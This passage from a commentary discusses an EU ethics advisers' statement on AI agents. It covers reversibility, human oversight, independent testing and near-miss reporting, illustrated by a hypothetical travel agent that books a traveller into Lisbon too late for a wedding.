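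The two groups argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published by the Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, recommends keeping existing EU law, including the AI Act, intact and enforcing it. Lower-risk uses may advance more quickly, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. They recommend continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and learning from failures and near misses.

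The attention to reversibility fills a gap in the Vienna Manifesto and suits agents well, since a refundable room and a non-refundable ticket may cost the same but call for different safeguards. The statement is not binding. Its call for more human oversight of highly autonomous systems is also hard to carry out, because the more an agent does without asking, the less of its work a person can check. For such systems, testing beforehand and a way to undo mistakes will probably protect people better than more requests for approval.

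DG Humana's title raises the question of whose agency the advisers want to protect. The statement's abstract names human agency, fundamental rights and democratic accountability, but several of its measures would strengthen Europe's independence from foreign companies. A European company's agent that landed Nora in Lisbon at two o'clock would be no better for her than an American one that did the same. An independent laboratory that tested AI travel agents could help her, if it published how often each one missed the time of an event.

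Reports of near misses could help her more directly. If another customer notices a late arrival and cancels in time, nobody suffers harm and there is nothing to sue over. The company may never learn of the mistake unless it asks why people cancel. If it did ask, and had to share the answers, it could correct the fault before the next wedding.
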